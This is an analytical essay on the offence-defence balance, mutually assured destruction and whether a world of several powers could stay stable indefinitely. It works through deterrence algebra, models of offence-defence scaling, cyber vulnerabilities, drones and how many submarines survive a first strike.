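# Offence-defence balance and whether several powers could stay stable indefinitely under mutually assured destruction

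## What durable stability among several powers would require

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to take or destroy what another holds, compared with protecting it. A weak state can hold out against a strong one when defence is easy, but a modest lead in wealth or weapons can end in conquest when attack is easy. Mutually assured destruction (MAD) means that each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, as the United States and the Soviet Union could for much of the Cold War. Strategists developed both ideas to explain why great powers do or do not go to war over years and decades. Some philosophers and forecasters now use them to ask whether a multipolar world, one with three or more major powers and none able to defeat all the others, could last indefinitely because attack would always be futile or would ruin the attacker.

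In a hypothetical world, three powers share 300 units of resources, a measure that combines land, people, industry and arms. A holds 120, B holds 100 and C holds 80. A is the strongest, but B and C together have 180, so A cannot expect to beat them both. A alone outweighs C by three to two, and A and B together outweigh it by nearly three to one. If C survives for a thousand years, something other than its size must have protected it, perhaps the resources an attacker would lose conquering it, fear of its retaliation, or B's interest in keeping A from taking it.

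### What "stable" can mean

*Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) defines a stable system as one likely to keep its essential features, with no nation dominant, most members surviving and no large-scale war. Because only most members must survive, a system could count as stable even if a power were eliminated. Suppose A and B send C a joint ultimatum, C gives in, and they divide its 80 units equally, leaving A with 160 and B with 140. C no longer exists, but two of the three powers survive, neither dominates and there has been no war. It is debatable, however, whether a world of two powers keeps the essential features of a world of three.

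Durable stability means that, over a stated and very long period, no major power disappears or falls under another's rule and no catastrophic war occurs. Both conditions are necessary, because a power can disappear without a war, and three powers could all survive a war that killed half their people.

A state can also keep its borders but lose what it cared about. Guive Assadi's paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the rise of farming as its model case. Farming produced more food from a given piece of land than foraging did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win territorial fights with foragers. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than foragers, and few people would have chosen that outcome for the world, but nearly everyone ended up living that way. In the Hear This Idea podcast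 episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi concedes that nobody left first-hand accounts of the change and claims only that his account is plausible.

The same thing could happen to B without a war. If A drops a custom that slows its growth, B may have to drop it too or fall behind, and after enough rounds B could become a country its founders would disown. This is called value drift, a change in a state's goals that its earlier decision-makers would not have endorsed. Durable stability is compatible with any amount of value drift, which is a reason to treat a power's survival and the survival of its values as separate questions.

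### A balance for ten years and a balance for good

Assadi points out that South Korea's economy is about twenty times the size of the North's, but the North has nuclear weapons and enough artillery in range of Seoul to wreck the city. The South therefore has a good reason not to attack this year or next, though it would lose that reason if someone invented an effective defence against shells and missiles.

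Relative wealth can change just as sharply. By Assadi's figures, Britain went from about 1% of world output to about 15% through the Industrial Revolution, and from a marginal political power to a leading one. A comparable spurt might take a country from 15% to 95%, unless its rivals sped up at nearly the same time. Planners can mostly ignore such shifts over ten years, but over a thousand years they are the main concern. A small yearly chance of war, tolerable over a decade, also adds up over that time.

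Invention may eventually reach technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people have invented all major technologies. After that, no new weapon would upset the balance. Assadi in Hear This Idea associates the engineer Eric Drexler with the argument that progress must slow because, under fixed laws of nature, most kinds of task probably have a best method, and improvements shrink as people approach it. That would make lock-in (a change after which some important feature of the future is very unlikely to alter) easier. But a standoff would have to survive the inventive period first, and the outcome locked in at the end could just as well be one power's victory.

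### Denial, punishment and the price of an attack

A defender can deter an attacker by denial, which means making the attack fail, or by punishment, which means inflicting damage that outweighs the attacker's gains. The distinction comes from the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, and Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* compares the two from the attacker's side. Punishment threatens great damage, but the defender is less likely to carry it out, because a state that retaliates with hugely destructive weapons invites the same in return. Denial threatens less damage, but the response is far more certain and the attacker can estimate the damage more easily. Snyder did not think anyone could draw a perfectly sharp line between the two, and the same army may do some of both.

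MAD deters attack purely by the threat of punishment and does nothing to block a first strike. It depends on each side's second-strike capability, meaning forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate.

A little algebra shows how much punishment is enough. Say that A is thinking of attacking C. Let G be what A gains, after the costs of fighting, if C does not retaliate. Let L be A's net loss if C does, and r the probability that C does. Count the present situation as zero. The expected value to A of attacking is then

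(1 − r)G − rL

and the attack does not pay when this is below zero, which is to say when rL is greater than (1 − r)G. Collecting the terms in r gives

r > G / (G + L)

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, the break-even chance of retaliation is 10/100, or 10%, and any higher chance should deter an attack. If the loss rises to 990, the threshold drops to 10/1000, or 1%. More destructive weapons therefore seem to make up for doubtful resolve. Yamashita gives an older version by the political scientist Alexander George, p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, where p is the probability of retaliation, C the attacker's costs, R the damage it suffers and B its benefit. Replacing C + R with L and B with G gives the same inequality.

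Denial works by lowering G, A's net gain from attacking. If C's fortifications cut that gain from 10 to 2 and the loss stays at 90, the chance of retaliation needed to deter A falls from 10% to about 2%. If they cut the gain to zero or below, C can deter A without retaliation.

Alan Vick's *Some Thoughts on Deterrence* (1983), a RAND Corporation paper, works through several such calculations but warns against relying on them, because the values are arbitrary and neither Washington nor Moscow made its decisions this way. Vick also thinks the formula fails as L grows without limit, where it implies that any chance of retaliation above zero should deter. People who regard death as infinitely bad still fly from Los Angeles to New York, knowing that planes sometimes crash, because they treat a small enough probability as zero. The psychology behind this comes from individuals, not cabinets deciding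 on war, so it is unclear where the cut-off lies for a government. Still, a defender who relies on a 1% chance of retaliation is assuming that the attacker won't treat it as zero.

The baseline of zero may not hold either, because it assumes that A loses nothing by waiting. Suppose A suspects that C is planning a strike, and so values waiting at −5. A now holds back only if it expects attacking to be worse than −5, and with G at 10 and L at 90 the threshold rises from 10% to 15%. C may have caused this suspicion by building weapons that look suited to a first strike. Vick, who takes this part of the analysis from Daniel Ellsberg's 1960 work, concludes that "wimps" and "bullies" both attract aggression, wimps because others can attack them without loss and bullies because they frighten others into striking first.

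The inequality describes one decision by one attacker. It gives no reason to think that G, L and r will keep their current values.

### Three ways to stop competition from choosing the future

Assadi describes three possibilities for preventing an evolutionary future, in which competition drives the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage to whoever adopts them but that almost nobody wants. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a world government. The fishers of Alanya in Turkey, for example, limited their licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot a day, and policed the scheme themselves. The third possibility is that defence is so much easier than attack that each community can ignore its competitors and live as it likes.

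If none of the three comes about, Assadi sees no way to avoid an evolutionary future. That yields a lower bound on its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi declines to give numbers, but made-up values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 produce a lower bound of 28%. These values assume that humanity still exists and is in charge. If there is a 10% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first, the bound falls to about 25%. A 63% chance of success at each step would be enough to lower it to 5%, which doesn't require great confidence in any single route. The actual probability could still be higher than 5%, because a world government might exist and prevent nothing.

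The formula's weak point is that it treats each factor as all or nothing. A, B and C might have a fairly good defensive position and a fairly good treaty, neither of them "strong", which together might hold competition in check. Under the formula, that counts as failure. Mixed cases like this are much of what makes MAD interesting, because the threat of retaliation could back a treaty that nobody would keep on trust, and a treaty could limit the weapons that threaten a power's ability to retaliate.

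A lasting standoff would follow the defensive route. Assadi's historical precedent for it is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced foragers from good land on the major continents, but they could not reach the most isolated islands until ocean navigation improved, and some Andamanese still live by hunting and gathering. The sea protected them as an unbeatable defence would have. The case is encouraging over a few thousand years but discouraging beyond that, because the protection lapsed when people far away learned to build better ships, which the islanders had no control over.

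Assadi leaves open whether anything like the sea will exist for future powers. Nobody knows whether the final state of technology favours defence. Even if it does, a group with unusual values would have to compete hard until the safe period began, giving up consumption now for benefits in the remote future, and people may not be willing to do that. Space might help the defender, who can see an attacker coming from far away, or the attacker, who can send a fast projectile from any direction. Assadi says on Hear This Idea, "I don't know who has the advantage".

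In the interview, Assadi also uses the word "defence" broadly. If every state had a bomb that could destroy the world, none could safely attack another, and Assadi counts that as a defensive advantage. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher on the long-term future, had called this an odd use of the term, and it is, because an extinction-level weapon (one whose use could kill all or nearly all people, its owner included) cannot block an attack and protects only through the threat of retaliation. It might, however, give its owner the same freedom to ignore its neighbours as a defence that blocks attacks.

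Even a perfect defence protects only what a power already holds. Hear This Idea raises a case in which whoever reaches a star first keeps it for good and nobody ever fights. Competition would still favour those who care most about grabbing stars. If another 300 units lie unclaimed in the three-power world and A takes them all, A then has 420 of the 600 units. B and C have lost nothing, but together they are now less than half as strong as A.

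### The rival end state

To last indefinitely, a multipolar world would have to avoid ever becoming a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that stayed mostly out of sight. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one will eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond. Assadi notes the same trend but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

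A singleton could halt arms races and other contests that no power can leave on its own. But if it turned out badly, no rival would be left to overtake it, take in its refugees or show that another way of life works. Bostrom says it might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other technology were good enough to stop challengers from emerging inside it. A multipolar world that fails may turn into a singleton, and if that singleton is secure, the change would be permanent.

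The border between a singleton and a multipolar world is less clear than the names suggest. Bostrom allows that a moral code which enforces itself everywhere could amount to a singleton, so a treaty that bound A, B and C tightly enough might be one too. Their world stays multipolar because each remains a separate power that the others have to take into account.

Whether stability among three powers, A, B and C, can last depends on several judgements that build on one another. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, because if C is easy to conquer, only allies or retaliation can save it. Retaliation helps only if C's forces would survive a first strike. If they would not, C may be tempted by an extinction-level weapon, but A would then have to believe that C would use a weapon that would kill C too. Ideally, C's threat would be reliably enforceable, meaning that others could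 verify that C would carry it out if, and only if, its stated condition were met. B's presence may make the situation more or less stable, since B can rescue C or help A divide it up. A may also make a bid for dominance by trying to become able to defeat B and C together, and they would have to notice in time and have some way to stop it. A's own leaders have a reason to hesitate, because research aimed at dominance may change what A itself wants, especially research on AI that could lock in a set of goals. Finally, the chance that any of this goes wrong in a given year has to be small enough for the length of time in question.

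## Estimating whether attack or defence has the advantage

If neither B nor the threat of retaliation protects C, C's survival depends on how hard it would be for A to conquer it. The usual starting point for estimating this is a 1978 article by the American political scientist Robert Jervis. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) counts it among the most influential articles on international relations of the preceding 25 years.

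### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis wanted to explain when the security dilemma is severe and when it is mild. The dilemma is that steps a state takes to make itself safer tend to make its neighbours less safe. If state A buys tanks because it fears state B, B sees tanks near its border and buys more of its own. Both may end up poorer and more frightened, even though neither wanted a war.

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two things. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which depends mostly on technology and geography. The second is whether a state can arm for defence in a way its neighbours can recognise as defensive. Together, these give four possible worlds.

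| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Neighbours can't tell defensive arms from offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first | A security dilemma, but peaceful states can all be fairly safe at once |
| **Neighbours can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression can succeed; aggressors give warning by what they buy | Doubly stable |

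Jervis thought that for most of history defending was usually easier than attacking, but offensive and defensive forces were hard to tell apart because the armies that man fortifications can also march. Europe before 1914 came closest to his most dangerous case, in which offence has the advantage and the forces are hard to tell apart, largely because of what its leaders believed. Bismarck's quick victories had persuaded them that whoever moved first would win the next war. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis thought that leaders who understood this would have found themselves in the "doubly stable" case, in which defence has the advantage and the forces can be told apart. After the First World War, Britain and France expected another deadlock, but Germany broke through in 1940.

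Leaders can misjudge the balance in either direction. Even if C can't be conquered, A's generals may think it can and start a ruinous war.

The balance also shifts over time. Fortresses held off most attackers in twelfth- and thirteenth-century Europe. By the end of the fifteenth century cannon could knock them down, and from about 1660 defenders regained much of their advantage. None of these phases lasted more than a few centuries, so anyone forecasting a thousand years ahead can't assume the present balance will last.

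### Putting a number on the balance

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, a 1998 reply to the theory's critics, Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to overcome $1 million of defending ones, the balance is 3 to 1. A higher ratio means the defender is safer.

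If each of the three powers commits everything it has, A outspends C by 1.5 to 1, and A and B together outspend C by 2.75 to 1. If an attacker must outspend the defender by 1.2 to 1 to win, A can conquer C alone. At 2 to 1, C is safe from A but not from A and B together. At 3 to 1, no two of the powers can conquer the third. The old military rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength doesn't show that C is safe, because it refers to strength at the place where the fighting happens. An attacker who picks the place can get three to one there with far less than three to one overall.

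The ratio is easy to confuse with the balance of power. An innovation that only one side has mastered makes that side stronger, whether or not it favours attack. People often conclude from 1940 that tanks favoured attack, but Germany had worked out how to use them and its opponents had not. Fearon points out that in the 1970s and 1980s, when both NATO and the Warsaw Pact knew how to use tanks, analysts thought the defence had the advantage on the front between them. To learn whether an innovation favours attack, one has to suppose that both sides use it well and then compare what a state can expect from attacking with what it can expect from defending.

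Both comparisons matter in a long standoff, because a weapon that favours defence once everyone has it could still let A conquer C during the five years when only A has it.

### Whether the theory survives its critics

One objection is that most weapons can serve both attack and defence. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said between the wars that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive because they can only be used once enemy planes arrive. Jervis replied that some cases are clear even if many are not. If a country has only fortresses, immovable artillery and enough soldiers to operate them, its neighbours have little to fear. The cost ratio also avoids part of the problem, because it measures the cost of taking territory and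 doesn't require anyone to classify weapons as offensive or defensive. But it doesn't help with Jervis's other variable, which is whether a state can tell if another state's weapons are meant for attack or defence.

*Grasping the Technological Peace* (Lieber 2000) raises a more damaging objection, based on history. It examines four innovations since 1850: railways, the artillery and small-arms revolution, the tank and nuclear weapons. The conventional view is that mobility (railways and tanks) favours attack, while firepower favours defence. Lieber concluded that technology occasionally favours one or the other, but that "perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war."

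Damon Coletta of the US Air Force Academy reviewed *War and the Engineers*, Lieber's later book on the subject, in Strategic Studies Quarterly. He thinks Lieber's argument mostly succeeds but has two complaints. The first is that Lieber separates equipment from the doctrine for using it, whereas his main target, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, does not, so Lieber never answers Van Evera's argument on its own terms. The second is that the balance of power, the explanation Lieber prefers, is about as hard to measure as the offence-defence balance he rejects, since power also depends on skill, geography and domestic harmony.

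Fearon used European wars since 1648 to test the theory that war is more common when attack has the advantage. He took long wars of attrition between roughly equal opponents as evidence that defence dominated, and short wars with decisive battles as evidence that attack did. By that test, defence dominated from 1648 to 1789 and attack was stronger from 1815 to 1914. The theory predicts more war in the second period, but there was less, and the wars were on average less bloody. The theory does fit the fact that states that share a border have fought each other far more often than states that don't. It also fits the absence of war between the great powers since the arrival of nuclear weapons, which Fearon counts as favouring defence when states deploy them securely.

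Fearon explains the mismatch by arguing that a stronger attack widens the range of possible outcomes of a war. When defence dominates, a king can fight over a border province with little fear of losing the throne. After Napoleon, wars more often put the whole regime at risk, which even greedy rulers tend to avoid.

Van Evera found a better fit with the period after 1815, but only by including diplomacy in the balance, so that Britain's readiness to oppose an aggressor counted as strengthening defence. Fearon objects that this comes close to saying that war is less likely when states try to avoid it. Lynn-Jones (2001) defends the approach in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* and finds many of the standard criticisms unpersuasive, but recommends replacing the single balance with separate ones for the world as a whole, for regions and for particular pairs of states.

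That seems right, and most of the historical criticism is about how often wars break out, while durable stability depends more on how they end. Suppose a defence-dominant world has 20 wars a century, each with a 0.1% chance of eliminating a major power, and an attack-dominant world has 4, each with a 10% chance. On average, the first world loses a major power once every 5,000 years, and the second loses one every 250 years. So even if Fearon's finding is entirely correct, C should still hope for strong defence, provided that the frequent wars stay small.

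*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with little military spending. They do worst when neither side has a large advantage, because deterring an attack takes heavy spending and any war is large. When attack has a large advantage, they do better than in the middle case, because wars are likely but quick and relatively cheap. However, the paper measures the states' welfare, and for a power that wants to exist in a thousand years, being conquered is about the worst outcome, even if the war is quick and cheap.

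### Why larger forces can help the attacker first

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the cost ratio of attack to defence often changes as both sides spend more, and can do so even if the technology stays the same. For example, if an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defence, it may need more or less than $6 million to overcome $2 million.

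A wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers can walk round it, but a wall along the whole border may be very hard to get past. Doubling the spending to cover the whole border therefore much more than doubles the protection. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian frontier, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany's 1940 plan depended on the gap.

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple model of an invasion in which the attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front. At most one unit of force can usefully fight at each point, and the attacker loses two units for every defending unit it destroys. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates on as few points as possible. They then give both sides forces of equal size and calculate how much of the attacking force gets through.

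As both sides add units equally, the amount the attacker gets through first rises and then falls. With one unit each, the defender has a tenth of a unit at every point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. With two units each, the attacker sends one unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each and gets 1.2 through. Three units each also gives 1.2. With four, the figure falls to 0.8, and with five it is zero, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker loses everything it sends.

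Real battles have reinforcements, uneven ground and messier casualties, but "How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" finds that the basic pattern survives reasonable adjustments for them. This pattern, called offensive-then-defensive scaling or OD-scaling, should appear when four conditions hold: a fully defended point is safe, enough spending can fully defend every point, lower spending leaves some points exposed, and the attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

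Even if an arms race between A, B and C leaves all their ratios unchanged, it could therefore make C much safer or much less safe, depending on where they start.

### A hundred software flaws

Software is where the argument matters most at present, because AI can multiply the effort that goes into finding flaws. A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users don't. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds any given one with probability q. The attacker finds a particular flaw with probability q and the defender misses it with probability 1 − q, so the expected number known only to the attacker is

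100q(1 − q)

At q = 0.1 this is 9. It peaks at 25 when q = 0.5, then falls to 9 at q = 0.9 and about 1 at q = 0.99. Better tools for both sides help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help the defender.

Even at q = 0.99, the attacker has a 63% chance of having at least one secret flaw. How much that matters depends on the attack. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli operation against Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, used four zero-days in Windows, and at q = 0.99 the chance of having four or more is only about 2%. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine common arguments that attack has the advantage, including that attackers need only one success, and nine that defence does, including that attackers have to get through every layer of defence.

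Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Programmers also keep writing code with new flaws, which helps the attacker unless the defender finds them faster than they appear. One side may also have much better tools. If the attacker finds 90% of the flaws and the defender independently finds 50%, only the attacker will know about 45% of them.

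The assumption that fails most badly is instant repair. The model treats a flaw as harmless the moment the defender finds it, but someone has to write a fix, test it and get people to install it. Let f be the share of the defender's discoveries that it fixes before the attacker can use them. The expected number of flaws open to the attacker becomes

100q(1 − fq)

| Chance that each side finds a flaw (q) | Flaws open to the attacker if all fixes are instant (f = 1) | If half the fixes come in time (f = 0.5) |
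|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 50 |

The attacker's advantage now peaks at q = 1/(2f). With f at 0.75, the defender starts to gain only once each side finds two thirds of the flaws. With f at 0.5 or below, better flaw-finding on both sides helps the attacker until q reaches 1. Whether defence wins in the end therefore depends at least as much on the speed of repair as on the power of the tools.

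### Software security in practice

The number of software vulnerabilities recorded each year has risen greatly since the 1990s. This is partly because there is more software and more people are looking for flaws, but the flaws don't seem to be running out. Attackers exploit only a small share of the recorded flaws. If that share holds steady while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles.

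Better tools could also make repair fall further behind, because an automated tool may report flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. Suppose, for illustration, that they fix only 4% in time. With f at 0.04 and q at 0.99, 95 of the 100 flaws stay open under the formula. The real danger would probably be smaller, since attackers may find far fewer flaws and many flaws are hard to exploit. But f would have to rise more than tenfold before the model had a turning point.

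Repair can be slow even when a weakness is well known and a replacement exists, as in cryptography. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could break much of the public-key cryptography that protects the internet. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first standards for resisting such a machine in August 2024, but large organisations need years to find and replace the old methods throughout their systems. Replacing them also can't protect messages that a spy agency has already copied in the old encrypted form.

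That weakness has been public for decades. A government that discovers a new weakness can warn everyone or keep the discovery for its own use. Other states can't easily tell which it is doing, because looking for flaws involves the same work whether the aim is to fix them or exploit them. That puts software in the top row of Jervis's table, and probably in the doubly dangerous corner as long as repair stays slow.

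The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, malicious actors and groups associated with states are using AI to assist in cyber operations. Lohn declines to give a single verdict on whether AI will help attack or defence, because it will help attackers in some parts of the contest and defenders in others. Lohn also cites the limited role of cyberattacks in Russia's invasion of Ukraine as some evidence that they offer attackers less than many people had believed. It is hard to conquer a country with cyberattacks, so the more serious danger to C is that A could use a hidden software flaw to disable C's radar or communications just before a conventional attack.

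### Pathogens and drones

Garfinkel and Dafoe left biological attack for future work, but their four conditions suggest that the attacker has a large advantage, at least for now. The defender has to protect every person. A vaccine protects against only one pathogen or a few related ones, and the attacker chooses which pathogen to release. Vaccines also take a long time to develop and deploy. The Covid-19 effort was exceptionally fast, and the first vaccination campaigns still began about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

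Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue more generally that exploiting an existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than defending against every possible attack. Their example is faked video, but the point applies at least as well to disease. They also note that AI that predicts how proteins fold can help people design new treatments or harmful agents.

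The direct evidence on AI is weaker than the level of concern would suggest. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those results justify caution but don't show that the models would provide such help. In the longer run defence might catch up, because clean indoor air and good protective equipment work against many airborne pathogens without anyone having to identify them first. A country that could afford both everywhere would come close to defending every point, but no country is near that level of coverage.

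A state that uses a contagious weapon risks the disease coming back across its border. For A, this risk is closer to a punishment than to a defence, and it does nothing to stop a small group that doesn't mind it.

Whether drones favour attack or defence depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose 100 drones attack a ship, the defender sends one interceptor drone against each, and each interceptor succeeds 80% of the time. Twenty drones get through. If each side uses 1,000 drones instead, 200 get through, and a ship that could survive 20 hits may not survive 200. Increasing both sides' numbers therefore helps the attacker even though the ratio is the same. If the defender sends two interceptors against each of the 1,000 attacking drones, only 40 get through, but the defender has to pay for twice as many interceptors.

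Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, though far from certain, that very large defensive swarms would eventually reverse this. Drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so they might fill the air around a target. Missile interceptors probably can't, because they would get in each other's way. Guns or other weapons may matter more than defensive swarms, in which case the calculation is of little use.

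Between 2023 and 2025 both armies in Ukraine used small armed drones in enormous numbers, and the front moved slowly, with heavy losses, which by Fearon's test suggests that defence had the advantage there. Over the same period long-range drones kept reaching cities and oil refineries far behind the lines. Drones may therefore have made it harder to take territory but easier to damage targets far behind the front. For C, that would mean a lower risk of conquest but a higher risk of harm.

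### Judging a new technology

The following steps can't produce a precise ratio, but they help to avoid the mistakes that have been most common.

1. Say who is attacking, who is defending and what the attacker wants. "Do drones favour attack?" has no answer until one knows whether the aim is to take a province or burn a refinery.
2. Suppose that both sides have the technology and use it well, and estimate what the attacker would have to spend to overcome a given defence. Then estimate separately how long one side might have the technology to itself. For AI, Corsi and colleagues suggest looking at who can get access to a system, how easily they can adapt it and how its developer releases it.
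3. Ask whether the defender could ever cover every weak point, and whether a covered point would really be safe. If so, more spending on both sides should eventually favour defence, and the next thing to estimate is how far away that is.
4. Compare how long it takes to exploit a weakness with how long it takes to repair one. In software this can reverse the answer from the previous step.
5. Check the estimate against real conflicts between roughly equal opponents, and find out what the relevant leaders believe, since they will act on that.
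6. Start again whenever spending or the technology changes a great deal.

The results for different technologies then have to be combined, because an attacker can use the technologies together. Suppose an attacker needs a 2 to 1 advantage to win on land, and A has only a 1.5 to 1 advantage over C. If A finds a flaw that shuts down C's air defences for a week, the advantage it needs on land might drop to 1.4 to 1 for that week, and A could win.

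## Checking that a state could still retaliate after a first strike

If A can beat C's army, C has to rely on B's help or on its own threat to retaliate, and that threat depends on what weapons C would have left after A struck first. Two states that can destroy each other do not have MAD if whichever strikes first would wipe out the other's weapons. In that case, both have a strong reason to strike first.

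### What has to survive

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discuss three ways to stop a rival from retaliating. A could destroy all of C's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could cut the links that carry C's launch orders. Or it could shoot down whatever C still launched. If A combines these methods, none of them has to work perfectly.

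C can protect its weapons by hiding them, moving them, hardening them or having a great many of them. Hiding works best at sea. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers mostly have to listen, and modern submarines make very little noise compared with the ocean. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) notes that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they occasionally collide. American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in. Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect, and their ports are close to US allies, so they stay near home in "bastions", stretches of sea that friendly ships, aircraft and attack submarines can guard.

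Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which move in short bursts between tunnels, bridges and netting. After A loses sight of a truck, the area it could be in grows with the square of the time elapsed. At 60 km/h, a truck could be anywhere within 20 km after 20 minutes, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys every truck within an area of 30 square kilometres, A needs about 42 warheads to be sure of destroying the truck. Cutting the delay to 10 minutes cuts that number by three quarters, and doubling the truck's speed multiplies it by four. Trucks mostly keep to roads, so the real numbers would be lower, but A would still gain a lot by looking more often, and C would still gain a lot by driving faster.

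Missile silos are fixed, usually in known locations, and rely on concrete for protection. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

Surviving weapons are useless if nobody can order their launch. Nuclear powers therefore keep several command posts, some airborne, and several ways of sending orders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. Russia's Perimeter system, which could retaliate automatically, serves the same purpose.

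### Ten submarines

Suppose that C has ten missile submarines at sea and no other nuclear weapons. A can destroy any submarine it finds, and it finds each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − p¹⁰

| Chance that A finds each submarine (p) | Average number of survivors out of ten | Chance that at least one of ten survives | Chance that at least one of twenty survives |
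|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 65% | 88% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 10% | 18% |

One surviving submarine may be enough, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure. With the earlier gain of 10 and loss of 90, A breaks even at a 10% chance of retaliation. If a surviving crew would certainly fire, the chance that C's fleet retaliates is very close to 10% even when A finds each submarine 99% of the time. If the crew would fire only half the time, the chance drops to about 5%, and on these numbers A attacks.

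The table probably makes C look safer than it is, because the submarines' fates are unlikely to be independent. Say that A normally finds each submarine with probability 0.1, but there is a 10% chance that it has secretly discovered a new way of sensing them, in which case it finds each with probability 0.99. A's overall chance of finding any given submarine is then about 19%. If the ten were independent, A would find them all about once in 17 million attempts. But the discovery, if A has made it, exposes the whole fleet at once, so the real chance is about

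0.1 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9%

Building more submarines hardly helps, since even with twenty the chance of losing them all is still about 8%. C would do better to put some warheads on trucks or in silos, which a new way of finding submarines can't threaten. Britain, which has only submarines, would suffer more from such a breakthrough than the United States, which also has bombers and missiles in silos.

Something like this happened to the Soviet Union. Cote (2019) recounts in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the US Navy developed low-frequency listening arrays in the 1950s that could continuously track its own missile submarine, the George Washington. The ocean turned out to hide American missile submarines but not Soviet ones, which were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Americans kept this secret. Winter-Levy thinks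 the US Navy was never good enough at tracking Soviet submarines to make a splendid first strike possible. Even so, a Soviet planner who trusted the independent figures would have been badly wrong about the fleet.

### Why a missile shield can weaken MAD

Suppose that C has 200 warheads and A builds a shield that can stop 20 of them, however many C launches.

| Share of C's warheads that A destroys first | Warheads C can still launch | Warheads that get past the shield |
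|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 180 |
| 80% | 40 | 20 |
| 90% | 20 | 0 |

The shield is nearly worthless against a full attack, since 180 warheads would ruin A about as thoroughly as 200. But if A strikes first and destroys 90% of C's force, C has only 20 warheads left, and the shield can stop them all. Without the shield, A would lose perhaps 20 cities in retaliation, which no sane government would accept. The shield therefore cuts L, A's loss from retaliation in the earlier inequality, to almost nothing, so C's resolve to retaliate no longer matters.

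C's leaders can also work out that 180 warheads will get through if they launch everything as soon as their radar shows an attack, but that none may get through if they wait to make sure the attack is real. This gives them a strong reason not to wait, and A, knowing this, has a reason to hurry too. C could instead build another 200 warheads, so that 40 survive a 90% strike and 20 get through, but A might see this as preparation for an attack.

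Interceptors threaten MAD when they protect cities. Those that protect only A's silos and command posts make A's ability to retaliate more secure but leave its cities exposed, so MAD still holds.

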